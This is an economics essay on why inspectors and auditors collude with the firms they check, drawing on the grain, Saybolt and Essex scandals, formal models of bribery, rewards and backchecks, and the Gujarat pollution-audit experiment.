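In the mid-1970s, federal prosecutors in New Orleans and other ports charged inspectors with taking bribes from people in the shipping and grain businesses. Some inspectors had certified dirty ships' holds as fit to carry grain, and others had graded grain too high. Grain companies also shipped less than their weight certificates stated. James Risser's reporting in the *Des Moines Register* brought the affair to national attention and won a Pulitzer Prize in 1976. That February the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that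 weaknesses in the inspection system had left it open to these abuses. Foreign buyers had told its staff that they were receiving poorer grain, or less of it, than they had paid for.

Congress responded with the United States Grain Standards Act of 1976, which created the Federal Grain Inspection Service. Federal employees, or state agencies acting under federal authority, took over inspection and weighing at export ports. Private agencies could continue inland, but the law barred them from having a financial interest in the grain business. This shift from private to public inspection came shortly before developing countries began hiring private inspectors because they distrusted their own officials.

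### Saybolt and the tanker *Essex*

Saybolt, a Dutch company, measures oil cargoes and tests their quality. In 1998 its American subsidiaries pleaded guilty in two federal cases and agreed to fines totalling $4.9 million.

One case concerned false laboratory results for petroleum products, including gasoline that had to meet clean-air rules. The clients who paid Saybolt's ordinary testing fee needed passing results to sell their fuel. In the other case, Saybolt paid a $50,000 bribe to Panamanian officials in 1995 to secure a site near the Panama Canal. Investigators apparently discovered the bribe because they were already looking into the laboratories. A jury later convicted the executive who ran Saybolt's American business.

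By then another part of the Saybolt group was working for the United Nations. The Oil-for-Food Programme, which began in 1996, allowed Iraq to sell oil while under sanctions if the money went into an account that the UN controlled. Saybolt's inspectors certified how much oil left the country.

In May and August 2001, the tanker *Essex* loaded its authorised cargo at Iraq's Mina al-Bakr terminal. After Saybolt's inspector had certified the quantity, the terminal pumped more oil aboard, roughly half a million barrels over the two voyages. Payment for the extra oil bypassed the UN account. The certified figures could have been accurate when measured but were too low by the time the ship sailed.

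The ship's captain exposed the scheme in October 2001 by writing to the UN and American authorities. In 2005 a US Senate subcommittee released Iraqi documents recording payments of about $105,000 to the inspector, which the subcommittee described as bribes from the Iraqi government. The UN's Independent Inquiry Committee, led by Paul Volcker, also investigated the loadings. In 2006 the trading company Trafigura, which had chartered the *Essex*, pleaded guilty in a Texas court to making false statements about the oil.

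These cases can't show how common collusion is, since successful collusion leaves no court record. But they weaken the usual argument for hiring private inspectors. Yang suggests that hiring them may make sense if competition gives firms strong incentives to stay honest. The Saybolt group kept its UN contract after its guilty pleas in 1998. Concern for its reputation keeps a firm honest only if its clients can and will go elsewhere, and there were few large inspection companies to choose from.

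Prosecutors, a reporter and a ship's captain exposed the three scandals. No routine backcheck is known to have revealed any of them, although a second measurement of the *Essex* just before it sailed should have caught the extra oil.

### Why governments stopped requiring inspection

Mandatory inspection for customs purposes peaked soon after 2000. *The Evolution of Customs Valuation in the Developing World* (Mikuriya, 2009) reports that the number of governments using it rose from 27 in 1993 to 41 in 2001. By 2008, the inspection industry's federation counted only 14 traditional contracts. Another 17 customs agencies were buying newer services, in which firms inspected only selected shipments or examined goods after they arrived.

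One reason for the decline was that inspectors' price estimates became less useful. Many early programmes were meant to prevent capital flight, which became less of a concern as governments lifted currency controls. The firms then concentrated on customs revenue. But after 2000, developing countries gradually began to apply the WTO's rules on customs valuation. Under these rules, customs could use the firm's estimate to question the importer's declared price, but not to replace it. If an importer declared rice at $350 a tonne and the inspector thought it was worth $400, customs could no longer simply charge duty on $400.

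Mikuriya also examined inspection in the Philippines, Kenya, Bangladesh and Togo. He found mixed effects on revenue and integrity, and little evidence that the firms passed on their skills to customs officers, which is unsurprising because a firm that trains customs to do without it loses the contract. Some governments depended on expensive contracts for years, and only those that made serious efforts to reform customs directly managed to end them. He adds that many governments had little capacity to oversee the firms they had hired. Mikuriya was a senior official at the World Customs Organization, whose members are the customs services that inspection firms partly replaced, and his conclusions suit their interests. But the World Bank had promoted inspection, and it published a note, *Increasing the Effectiveness of Preshipment Inspection Services*, in which Dutz also warned governments not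 to treat inspection as a substitute for reforming customs.

WTO members reached the Trade Facilitation Agreement in 2013, and it took effect in 2017. The agreement gives no specific reason for its ban on requiring inspection for classification and valuation, but its preamble states the general aim of speeding up the movement, release and clearance of goods. By then, critics of mandatory inspection objected mainly to cost, delay and governments' failure to build their own customs services, and collusion by inspectors was at most a minor concern.

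## When does it pay a verifier to collude?

A verifier and a declarant both stand to gain from a false report if it earns them more than they expect to lose through exposure. A short inequality expresses this condition and shows how fees, fines, rewards and backchecks affect the decision to collude.

### The price of a false report

Suppose an importer brings in 10,000 tonnes of maize at $200 a tonne, owes 10 per cent duty, and declares only 8,500 tonnes. If the inspector confirms the false figure, the importer gains *G*, the $30,000 saved in duty. If someone later exposes the lie, the importer loses *D*, which includes the unpaid duty and any fine. If the chance of exposure is *p*, the importer expects to gain *G* − *pD* from the false report, and would pay up to that amount for it.

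An inspector who certifies the false figure collects the bribe but has a probability *p* of losing *V*, the sum of penalties and lost future work. Reporting honestly earns the inspector *r*, any reward the government pays for catching a false declaration, but may lose *L*, the fees the offended client would otherwise have kept paying. The smallest bribe worth taking is therefore *pV* + *r* − *L*.

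The two can strike a deal if the importer's maximum is more than the inspector's minimum:

G − pD > pV + r − L

Rearranging this gives the collusion condition:

G + L − r > p(D + V)

The left side is what the pair gain by lying, and the right side is what they expect to lose. The bribe doesn't appear, because it only moves money between them.

Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, derive a similar condition for police officers and public inspectors. In their model, an offender bribes an enforcer whenever the expected fines on both of them for bribery total less than the fine the offender avoids minus the enforcer's reward. That condition has no *L* because a police officer doesn't depend on offenders for work.

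For the maize, suppose that exposure would cost the importer $90,000 and the inspector $120,000, or $210,000 between them.

| Case | What the pair gain | Chance of exposure that deters them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No lost fees, no reward | $30,000 | Above 14.3% |
| Honesty costs $30,000 in fees | $60,000 | Above 28.6% |
| Same lost fees, but a $15,000 reward | $45,000 | Above 21.4% |

If a backcheck always exposes a false report, the government has to reweigh just over one cargo in seven in the first case and just over two in seven in the second. The $15,000 reward offsets half the lost fees and halves the difference between those two rates.

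The threat of losing fees can also lead an inspector to collude without a bribe. With $30,000 of fees at stake and no reward, an inspector who faces a 10 per cent chance of exposure expects to lose $12,000 by lying and $30,000 by telling the truth, and so will certify the false figure. The same is true at any chance of exposure below 25 per cent. Investigators who search for suspicious payments would find nothing in these cases.

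Future fees can therefore encourage an inspector to be honest or to lie. They count towards *V* if the government will cancel the work when it discovers a lie, and towards *L* if the importer will cancel it when the inspector tells the truth. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, later tested what happens when factories stop choosing and paying their own auditors.

### What the condition leaves out

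The condition treats both parties as risk-neutral, so they regard a 10 per cent chance of losing $120,000 as equivalent to losing $12,000 for certain. Many inspectors would consider the first worse because it could ruin them, so they would refuse some deals that the condition predicts they would accept. Some would also refuse because they dislike taking bribes.

It also assumes that money moves from importer to inspector at no cost. If hiding the payment takes a fifth of it, the chance of exposure needed to deter the pair in the first case falls from 14.3 to 12.5 per cent. Polinsky and Shavell describe other obstacles. An inspector who has taken a bribe can demand more by threatening to report the importer anyway, and the importer can threaten to expose the inspector unless the money is returned. They add that the pair can often avoid these problems, for example if the inspector hands over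 the evidence and neither keeps a record of the payment. The two may also fail to agree because each misjudges what the other would accept.

Finally, it assumes that an honest inspector would find the missing tonnes. This matters if the importer pays the inspector not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish this kind of deal from an agreement to misreport what an inspection has already found. Suppose an honest inspection would find the shortfall only half the time. At a 10 per cent chance of exposure, the importer would pay up to $21,000 to an inspector who has already found it, but only $10,500 to one who has yet to look, because the inspection might miss it anyway. That is less than the $12,000 the inspector expects to lose, so there is no deal. But an inspector who never looked can plead carelessness. If the penalty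 for carelessness is only $60,000, the expected loss drops to $6,000 and both sides can gain from a deal. Bac and Kucuksenel show that an authority can ignore this kind of collusion when inspection is cheap and likely to find something.

The figures also depend on who takes the bribe. An inspection company may stand to lose $120,000, but an employee who takes the bribe privately might lose only a job worth $30,000 more than the alternatives. The importer and the employee together then stand to lose $120,000 instead of $210,000, and deterring them takes a 25 per cent chance of exposure. A company's reputation does little to restrain an employee who can sell its signature and leave the company with the damage. But an employee may not care whether the company loses a client, unless the company punishes staff whose honesty loses it business.

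### Paying for evidence that a supervisor could hide

In Tirole's early model of collusion, a supervisor sometimes obtains proof of how productive an agent is and sometimes learns nothing. The supervisor can't forge proof but can hide it and claim to have found nothing. The agent will pay the supervisor to hide proof that would lead the principal to offer less generous terms. The principal can't tell when the supervisor is hiding proof, because supervisors sometimes do find nothing.

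The principal's remedy is to outbid the agent by paying the supervisor to produce the proof. In the maize case, with no lost fees and no chance of later exposure, the reward would have to be $30,000, which is all the duty the government would recover. The government would rarely have to pay it, because an importer who expects an honest report has no reason to hide the maize. In Tirole's model, by contrast, the agent doesn't choose how productive to be, so the supervisor keeps finding proof and the principal keeps paying for it.

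Exposure and rewards can substitute for each other. If the chance of exposure is 10 per cent, the government needs to offer a reward of only $9,000, because the pair already expect to lose $21,000. This is one reason to keep backchecking even when inspectors earn rewards.

### Pay worth losing

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) started much of this literature. According to a published summary, Becker and Stigler suggest keeping enforcers honest either by paying them more and monitoring them, or by making them partners of the victims in claiming compensation. The partnership works like the reward *r*. An inspector who received half of the recovered duty on the maize would earn $15,000, the reward in the table above.

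Higher pay discourages collusion by raising *V*, which is how much more the job is worth to the inspector than their next-best one, over all the years they expect to stay. Suppose an inspector who takes a $16,500 bribe would keep the money if exposed but lose the job. Honesty is the better choice only if the chance of exposure multiplied by *V* is at least $16,500. At a 10 per cent chance, *V* must be at least $165,000. At 20 per cent, $82,500 is enough. Higher pay has no effect without backchecks, because inspectors who take bribes are never caught and so keep their jobs.

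An inspector in the final year of a job has little future pay to lose, so a government that wants honesty to the end has to concentrate the extra pay in that year. In the two-period model, the last period's wage must be high enough to deter bribery by itself. The first period's wage can be lower, because an inspector dismissed early also loses the high wage to come. A pension that inspectors lose if caught has the same effect as the high final wage.

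Extra pay is expensive if the government gets nothing back from honest inspectors. Polinsky and Shavell note that Becker and Stigler also considered making enforcers post bonds. If an inspection company deposits $120,000, earns interest on it, and forfeits it if caught colluding, the government can raise *V* without raising the company's fees. But the company must have the money and must trust the government not to invent an excuse for keeping it.

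Governments often rely on an inspection company's reputation, instead of a bond, to keep it honest. Dequiedt, Geourjon and Rota-Graziosi (2009), in *Contrats Incitatifs et Réforme des Douanes dans les PED*, doubt that reputation is a strong enough incentive. Import inspection programmes are temporary, so a company has a limited future with any one government. Four companies also held more than 90 per cent of a market worth about $650 million in 2007, which weakens the threat of dismissal, as in Saybolt's case.

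### When a heavier penalty makes things worse

Under this condition, raising *D* or *V* makes collusion less attractive, but heavier penalties do not always help. In *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, Mookherjee and Png (1995) study an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution, and find that a higher penalty for corruption may increase pollution.

One way this can happen is that the inspector stops looking. Suppose the maize inspector has no reward or fees at stake and must spend $2,000 on a thorough search. At a 10 per cent chance of exposure, the pair gain $30,000 and expect to lose $21,000, which leaves $9,000 to share. If they split it evenly, the inspector gets $4,500, so it pays to search the ship and take a bribe to hide what the search finds. If the government then raises the inspector's penalty from $120,000 to $180,000, the pair have only $3,000 to share, and the inspector's $1,500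 doesn't cover the cost of the search. The inspector therefore doesn't search, and the importer hides 1,500 tonnes without bribing anyone.

If the government raises the inspector's penalty above $210,000, the bribery ends, but the inspector still has no reason to search. Rewards for finding false declarations can solve this, since they give the inspector a reason to search as well as to report honestly. Mookherjee and Png conclude that bribery is an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and that society should eliminate it. Polinsky and Shavell point out that this conclusion depends on assuming that fines have no upper limit. In practice, an inspector can't pay more than they own, so a government may be unable to raise the penalty past the range where it does harm.

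Penalties for the original misdeclaration can also encourage collusion. Suppose customs fines the importer $60,000 whenever the inspector reports the missing maize. Once the inspector has found the maize, silence saves the importer $90,000 in duty and fines. *G* has tripled, so the government needs a 42.9 per cent chance of exposure, rather than 14.3 per cent, to prevent a deal. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, find the same effect in a model of shareholders who use auditors to check a manager. A larger punishment for the manager increases the bribe the manager may offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. They conclude that shareholders shouldn't aim for maximum deterrence, even if auditing costs nothing and punishments have no limit.

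Polinsky and Shavell nevertheless find that the fine for the original offence should be as high as possible. In their model, the government may leave some bribery in place, and an offender who expects to pay a large bribe has less reason to offend. In the maize case, with the $60,000 fine and a 10 per cent chance of exposure, the pair have $69,000 to share, and an even split requires a bribe of $46,500. The expected cost of exposure adds $9,000, so the importer expects to pay $55,500 to avoid $30,000 in duty. An importer who foresees this will declare the full cargo and have no reason to pay a bribe.

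This deterrent effect depends on when the importer and inspector negotiate. If they negotiate before the importer files the declaration, the importer can reject the inspector's price and declare honestly. *G* is then only the $30,000 of duty, and the fine gives the inspector no extra bargaining power. A heavy fine therefore deters an importer who has never met the inspector more than one who already has an arrangement with them.

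### Sending an outside auditor now and then

An authority that can't trust its regular inspector can sometimes send another one. In Kofman and Lawarree's model, shareholders have internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, and external auditors, who cost money but never collude. Kofman and Lawarree show that random external audits can keep the internal auditors honest.

If an outside inspection of a maize cargo costs $10,000 and always finds the truth, the government can deter collusion without paying for one on every cargo. It can use its regular inspector and send an outsider to a random 15 per cent of cargoes, at an average cost of $1,500 a cargo for outside inspections. This is enough if the regular inspector loses no fees by being honest. If importers can take their business elsewhere after an honest report, and the inspector would lose $30,000 in fees, the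 government needs outsiders for about 29 per cent of cargoes, which nearly doubles the average cost to $2,900.

The outsider must visit after the regular inspector has reported, or at least without warning. If the importer and the regular inspector know which cargoes the outsider will check, they can be honest about those and lie about the rest. The savings also depend on outsiders never colluding, but an outsider who hopes to win the same importer's business is as tempted to collude as the regular inspector.

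Kofman and Lawarree add that auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has enough to lose. If the importer is a shell company with no assets, *D* is close to zero whatever the legal penalty. Deterrence then depends entirely on the inspector's penalty, and in the first maize case the chance of exposure needed to deter collusion rises from 14.3 to 25 per cent.

### Keeping the inspector's incentives secret

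An importer who knows what an inspector stands to lose can work out the smallest bribe the inspector will take. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2018) ask whether an authority can prevent bribery by hiding this information from the importer.

In their model, if the authority catches an inspector lying, the inspector loses their pay, but the importer escapes because the evidence is gone. Suppose again that the importer gains $30,000 by hiding the maize and that the chance of exposure is 10 per cent. If every inspector has the same pay, each must have $300,000 to lose to make bribery unprofitable for the importer. Without collusion, the authority would not need to put any of the inspectors' pay at risk. Ortner and Chassang suggest that some schemes work at first and then fail because people take time to discover that inspectors respond to bribes.

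Now suppose that an honest report costs the importer $60,000, half in duty and half in fines. The authority secretly puts $300,000 at stake for half of its inspectors and nothing for the rest. The importer has two sensible choices:

- Offer a token bribe. Half of the inspectors accept, and the importer gains almost $30,000. The other half refuse and report the maize, and the importer ends up $30,000 worse off than if they had declared it. On average, the importer gains nothing.
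- Offer slightly more than $30,000. Every inspector accepts, but the bribe uses up the whole gain.

Neither is profitable, although the authority has cut the average stake from $300,000 to $150,000. It can cut the average further by spreading the stakes over many levels. In Ortner and Chassang's best scheme, the share of inspectors with at most *w* at stake is (*k* − *G*)/(*k* − *pw*), where *k* is what an honest report costs the importer. Half of the inspectors still have nothing at stake, but the average falls to about $92,000. The saving from the original $300,000 is more than 50 per cent whenever an honest report costs at least twice the gain from cheating.

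They compare this to Operation Ampscam in New York, in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who offered bribes to get poor work approved. The contractors couldn't tell an ordinary inspector from one who was almost impossible to corrupt.

Secrecy fails if inspectors can prove what they have to lose by showing their contracts to importers. An inspector with nothing at stake would want to do this, because importers are more willing to bribe someone who is sure to accept. Importers can then go back to offering each inspector the lowest bribe that inspector will accept.

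Secret pay can also backfire if importers are already uncertain about inspectors in other ways, such as how much each one dislikes lying. If few inspectors have little reluctance to lie and the number rises steeply at higher levels of reluctance, paying some inspectors less makes more of them willing to collude than paying others more deters. The authority would then do better with equal pay. Ortner and Chassang give a precise condition for this, but an authority is unlikely to know enough about its inspectors to apply it.

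They suggest testing with data instead, by comparing inspectors who already have different stakes within the same programme, where importers can't tell them apart and so treat them alike. If inspectors with more unequal stakes report more fraud on average than those with equal stakes, given the same total budget, a small move towards unequal stakes should reduce fraud. This holds only for small changes, since importers will adjust their bribes to large ones. It also assumes that each inspector responds only to their own incentives and not to what colleagues earn. Comparing the total number of reported frauds before and after a reform won't work, because reports fall both when importers become more honest and when inspectors become more corrupt.

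### How rewards invite extortion

An inspector who can't forge evidence can't collect a reward by accusing an honest importer. With soft information, an inspector could report 11,500 tonnes on a ship that carried 10,000 and claim the reward, or threaten to do so unless the importer pays.

Suppose the government pays the inspector, so that no fees depend on the importer, and an inspector exposed for a false accusation returns the reward and loses $120,000. If the chance of exposure is *q*, the threat is credible only when the inspector would profit by carrying it out:

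(1 − q) × r > q × 120,000

A $15,000 reward meets this condition when *q* is below 11.1 per cent. At 10 per cent, a false accusation earns the inspector an expected profit of $1,500. It costs the importer an expected $27,000, because customs charges $30,000 in extra duty and refunds it only if the lie is discovered. If the importer instead pays the inspector any amount between $1,500 and $27,000, both are better off than they would be with a false report.

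The table shows how different rewards affect bribery and extortion when the chance of exposing either kind of lie is 10 per cent.

| Reward | Bribery pays below | Threat is credible below | Result at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.3% | Never | Bribery |
| $5,000 | 11.9% | 4.0% | Bribery |
| $10,000 | 9.5% | 7.7% | Neither |
| $15,000 | 7.1% | 11.1% | Extortion |
| $30,000 | Never | 20.0% | Extortion |

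Rewards between $9,000 and about $13,300 prevent both bribery and extortion. This range shrinks as exposure becomes less likely, and disappears when the chance of exposure is below about 8.8 per cent. At 5 per cent, the government would have to offer $19,500 to stop bribery, but any reward above about $6,300 makes false accusations profitable. If it offered $10,000, dishonest importers would pay bribes and honest ones would pay extortion.

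Polinsky and Shavell show that a government that weighs the cost of enforcement will generally either pay the highest reward that still deters false accusations and tolerate bribery, or pay just enough to end bribery and tolerate extortion. If a range of rewards would end bribery and still deter false accusations, the government is overspending on exposing false accusations and could save money by checking less, until no such range remained. This assumes the government knows all the figures. If it has to guess them, it has good reason to pay for a margin of safety.

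Extortion weakens deterrence, because people save less by obeying the law if they may have to pay anyway. Polinsky and Shavell give an example in which an offence carries a $10,000 fine and enforcers catch 11 per cent of offenders. Without corruption, an offender expects to pay $1,100, so the fine deters anyone who would gain less than that from the offence. They then assume that enforcers take bribes worth 70 per cent of the fine, and extort the same amount from innocent people 30 per cent as often as they catch offenders. An offender now expects to pay $770 and an innocent person $231, so the fine deters only people who would gain less than the difference, $539. Bribery accounts for $330 of the fall from $1,100, and extortion for the other $231.

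Polinsky and Shavell also conclude that governments shouldn't penalise extortion at all. An inspector who risks a fine for accepting $10,000 to drop a false accusation may profit more by going ahead with the accusation and collecting the reward. That is worse for the importer, who would rather have paid the $10,000. They would instead impose the highest possible penalty on false accusations, which makes the inspector's threat less believable. They accept that penalising extortion may make sense under different assumptions.

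False accusations should be easier to expose than collusion when someone can repeat the measurement. An importer who really has 10,000 tonnes will ask for a second weighing, while one who has bribed the inspector will keep quiet. The chance of exposure may then be 10 per cent for collusion but 50 per cent for a false accusation, which leaves a wide range of safe rewards. This advantage exists only if the importer has somewhere to complain and is not deterred by fear of retaliation, as some exporters were under the WTO agreement.

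An inspector who depends on an importer for fees has more reason to collude with the importer, but less reason to extort it. Accusing the importer means losing its future fees, whether the accusation is true or false. With $30,000 of fees at stake, no reward below that amount could make a threat of false accusation credible. A government that takes over paying inspectors should therefore be more careful with rewards than one that leaves payment to importers.

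### Deals that no court would enforce

Neither party to a bribe can sue if the other breaks the agreement. *The Value of Delegated Quality Control and Market Size* (Saak, 2016) describes how this hinders collusion between a manufacturer and the auditor it hires to check its products. A manufacturer that promises to pay after the report can sell the goods and then refuse to pay, while an auditor paid in advance can keep the money and refuse to approve the goods.

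Repeated dealing can remove this obstacle. Suppose the maize importer and the inspector face a 10 per cent chance of exposure, with no lost fees or rewards, and agree on a $16,500 bribe. After expected penalties, each gains $4,500 a cargo. If the bribe is due after the report, the importer could keep the $16,500, but the inspector would then refuse to cooperate again and the importer would lose the $4,500 gain on every later cargo. Paying is worthwhile if the importer expects at least four more deals.

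If the importer pays first, the inspector can take the money, report honestly and avoid the $12,000 expected penalty. Sticking to the deal is worthwhile if the inspector expects at least three more. They can also pay half before the report and half after it. Neither then has as much to gain by cheating, and two more deals are enough to keep both of them loyal. (These figures count future gains at full value. A pair who care less about the future would need to expect more deals.)

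An inspector who stays at one port for years can easily have this many dealings with an importer. Polinsky and Shavell point out that an enforcer who wants future bribes has a reason to honour past ones, whether the next bribe comes from the same offender or someone else. An inspector with a reputation for keeping corrupt promises may find new partners without negotiating with each from scratch.

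The same repetition can keep an inspector honest if the inspector's future income depends on the people who rely on the report. In Saak's model, consumers stop buying when they learn of bad quality, and the manufacturer then stops employing the auditor, who loses future fees. The auditor will do the job properly only if those fees are valuable enough. Having several clients can help, because an auditor who cheats for all of them at once is easier to catch. The auditor also gains more from doing so, but Saak finds that the fee each client must pay to keep the auditor honest still falls.

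Customs inspection has a weaker version of this discipline. A false report loses the importing government revenue, but the government may not find out for years, and its contract with the inspection company may end before then. The company can keep doing private business with importers and exporters after the government programme closes. As the contract nears its end, the company has less government work to lose if it is caught lying, but telling the truth could still lose it just as much in private fees. This follows from the condition, but nobody appears to have measured whether inspectors became more lenient near the end of their contracts.

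Declarants who deal with the same inspectors repeatedly can also threaten them instead of paying them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel study an agent who discourages reports by threatening to retaliate against whoever makes them. An importer might tell an inspector that any unexpected visit from customs will cost the inspector's company its other contracts. The threat works best if customs acts only when the inspector reports a problem, because every visit then shows that the inspector made a report. Customs can protect the inspector by reweighing some cargoes that passed inspection and leaving some suspicious ones alone. This wastes some visits and misses some fraud, but the importer can no longer be sure that a visit followed a report.

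## Does it matter who chooses and pays the verifier?

A verifier may lie to keep a client even if nobody offers a bribe. Whether a verifier loses clients by being honest depends on who chooses it and who pays its fee, and these can be different parties.

### Four arrangements

| Who chooses | Who pays | Example | What a lenient verifier can gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declarant | Declarant | Factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India, under the old rules | Repeat work, new clients, bribes |
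| Government | Declarant | A Chilean town with one licensed vehicle-testing station | Bribes |
| Government | Government | Most preshipment inspection | Bribes, or private work for the same traders |
| Lottery | Central pool | Gujarat audits in a field experiment | Bribes |

Who chooses a verifier may matter more than who pays it, though critics of auditing often object that the client pays. If drivers must use the only vehicle inspection station in town, they pay it whether their cars pass or fail, so the station won't lose customers by failing a car.

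Yang reports that the client government pays the fee for preshipment inspection in most programmes, and importers pay it in some. He estimates that the fees averaged 1.3 per cent of tax revenue between 1990 and 2000 in the countries that used inspection.

Inspection firms usually charge about 1 per cent of the value inspected, with a minimum of about $250, so they have a small stake in the figure they check. Suppose an importer declares $4 million worth of rice at $3 million. If the contract bases the fee on the inspector's valuation, exposing the lie raises the fee from $30,000 to $40,000. But at 20 per cent duty, the lie saves the importer $200,000, which is 20 times the extra fee. If the contract bases the fee on the declared value, the firm earns nothing extra by exposing the lie.

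Under the same formula, the firm earns more if it accepts a price that an importer has overstated to move money abroad. Certifying the $4 million of rice at $5 million earns it another $10,000. A finance ministry that mainly wants more duty may not complain, which gives a firm hoping to renew its contract a second reason to prefer high values.

A percentage fee also doesn't reward effort, since the firm collects the same amount whether it weighs the rice or copies the invoice. The minimum fee has an odd effect of its own. It applies to any shipment worth less than $25,000, so a $20,000 order earns the firm $250 if it travels as one shipment and $1,000 if the importer splits it into four. (These incentives follow from the arithmetic. Nobody appears to have measured whether they changed what inspectors reported.)

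### Audits that cost less than the measurements

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on changing who chooses and pays the verifier. It reports a two-year experiment run with Gujarat's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit. For the plants in the study, a private firm visited three times a year, sampled the waste water and chimney gases, and sent the results to the regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee, but the other rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

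Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, or roughly $480. Collecting and testing all the samples at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, should have cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors and factory managers said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

The regulator thought the audits were too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review. Factory owners then went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them.

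An earlier draft of the paper, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012), contains a model that explains why a false report might be cheaper than an honest one. In the model, an auditor known for leniency attracts more work. To buy a false report, a plant must pay at least:

honest fee − value of a lenient reputation + (chance of exposure × future work lost)

Suppose an auditor's future work is worth 100,000 rupees with a reputation for leniency and 80,000 without one, and exposure for lying would end that work. At a 5 per cent chance of exposure, a false report adds 20,000 rupees of future work but carries an expected loss of 5,000, so the auditor would accept 15,000 less for it than for an honest report. At 20 per cent, the auditor would charge the same for either report. If a lottery assigns auditors, leniency attracts no clients, so future work is worth 80,000 rupees either way. At the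 same 20 per cent chance, a false report would then cost the plant 16,000 rupees more than an honest one.

### Changing four things at once

The experiment covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
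- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges backchecked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings at the plants, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

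Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants still under the old rules. Those results went only to the researchers and had no effect on anyone's pay. The researchers could then compare the auditor's reading with an independent one in both groups. Studies of customs inspection have mostly lacked an independent reading.

The readings for suspended particulate matter, the fine dust in chimney gases, show how the auditors lied. The table gives the share of readings just under the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, between 75 and 100 per cent of it.

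| | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the dust limit, while the backchecks found that 59 per cent did. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who was only protecting polluters would have had no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so some were probably writing down a safe number without measuring anything.

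Across all pollutants, the backchecks found that about 56 per cent of readings at plants under the old rules met the standard, while auditors reported that about 85 per cent did, so auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29 per cent of cases. The new rules reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some dishonesty remained, as the 39 per cent in the table shows. In the draft, Duflo and colleagues add that auditors lied most about the pollutants most likely to bring a penalty, even under the new rules. The collusion condition predicts this pattern, since a plant will pay more for a lie that saves it more.

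### The same auditors under both sets of rules

More auditors volunteered to work under the new rules than the experiment needed, and they could use their spare capacity to work for plants under the old rules. Nine firms worked under both sets of rules in the first year and 15 in the second, so Duflo and colleagues could compare how the same firm audited under each.

Firms that worked under both the old and new rules were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new ones. This is larger than the 15-point gap between the two groups as a whole, so the new rules didn't succeed merely by attracting more honest firms. The firms' extra income can't explain the difference either, because a firm with more money had it while working in both groups.

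This comparison is less conclusive when the researchers measure each report against its backcheck. The same-firm estimate is similar in size to the overall one, but the sample is small and the estimate is not statistically significant at conventional levels. A firm could also have sent its more careful staff to the plants where backchecks were likely. In that case the firm would have responded to the rules, but individual inspectors may not have changed their behaviour.

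Certifying good firms isn't enough for a regulator. These firms all held the same certificate and knew how to measure pollution, but they reported differently depending on who had hired them and who was checking.

### Why nobody can say which change worked

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Testing them separately would have meant dividing 473 plants into groups too small to give useful estimates.

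The effect of each part also depends on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the backchecks. If a lottery assigned auditors but the fee stayed at 24,000 rupees, the auditors couldn't afford to do the work. Raising the fee without backchecks would let them keep the extra money and invent the readings as before. A separate estimate of each part's effect might therefore mean little.

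Reported pollution at plants under the new rules was falling during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, with no such jump at the other plants. This suggests that accuracy pay helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing, and something else could have changed for the plants under the new rules at the start of the second year.

Late in the experiment, auditors who had recently had a plant backchecked reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, where nobody had told them to expect checks. Duflo and colleagues regard this evidence as tentative, but it fits the idea that auditors respond to the chance of exposure even when the plant still pays them.

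Higher pay probably mattered less than it seems. The new fee was 21,000 rupees above the old average, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that travelling to the plants and doing the tests added 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs. So an honest auditor under the new rules made less profit, on average, than one who had skipped the measurements under the old rules.

### What the factories did

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues surveyed both groups of plants and found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at those under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

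Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where it was over 10 times the limit. Accurate reports therefore exposed mainly the worst polluters to these penalties. The average improvement also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

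Each year, about 30 per cent of plants under the new rules submitted no audit, similar to the rate under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues suspect that the plants that submitted none under the old rules included especially dirty ones.

### Garages that compete to pass cars

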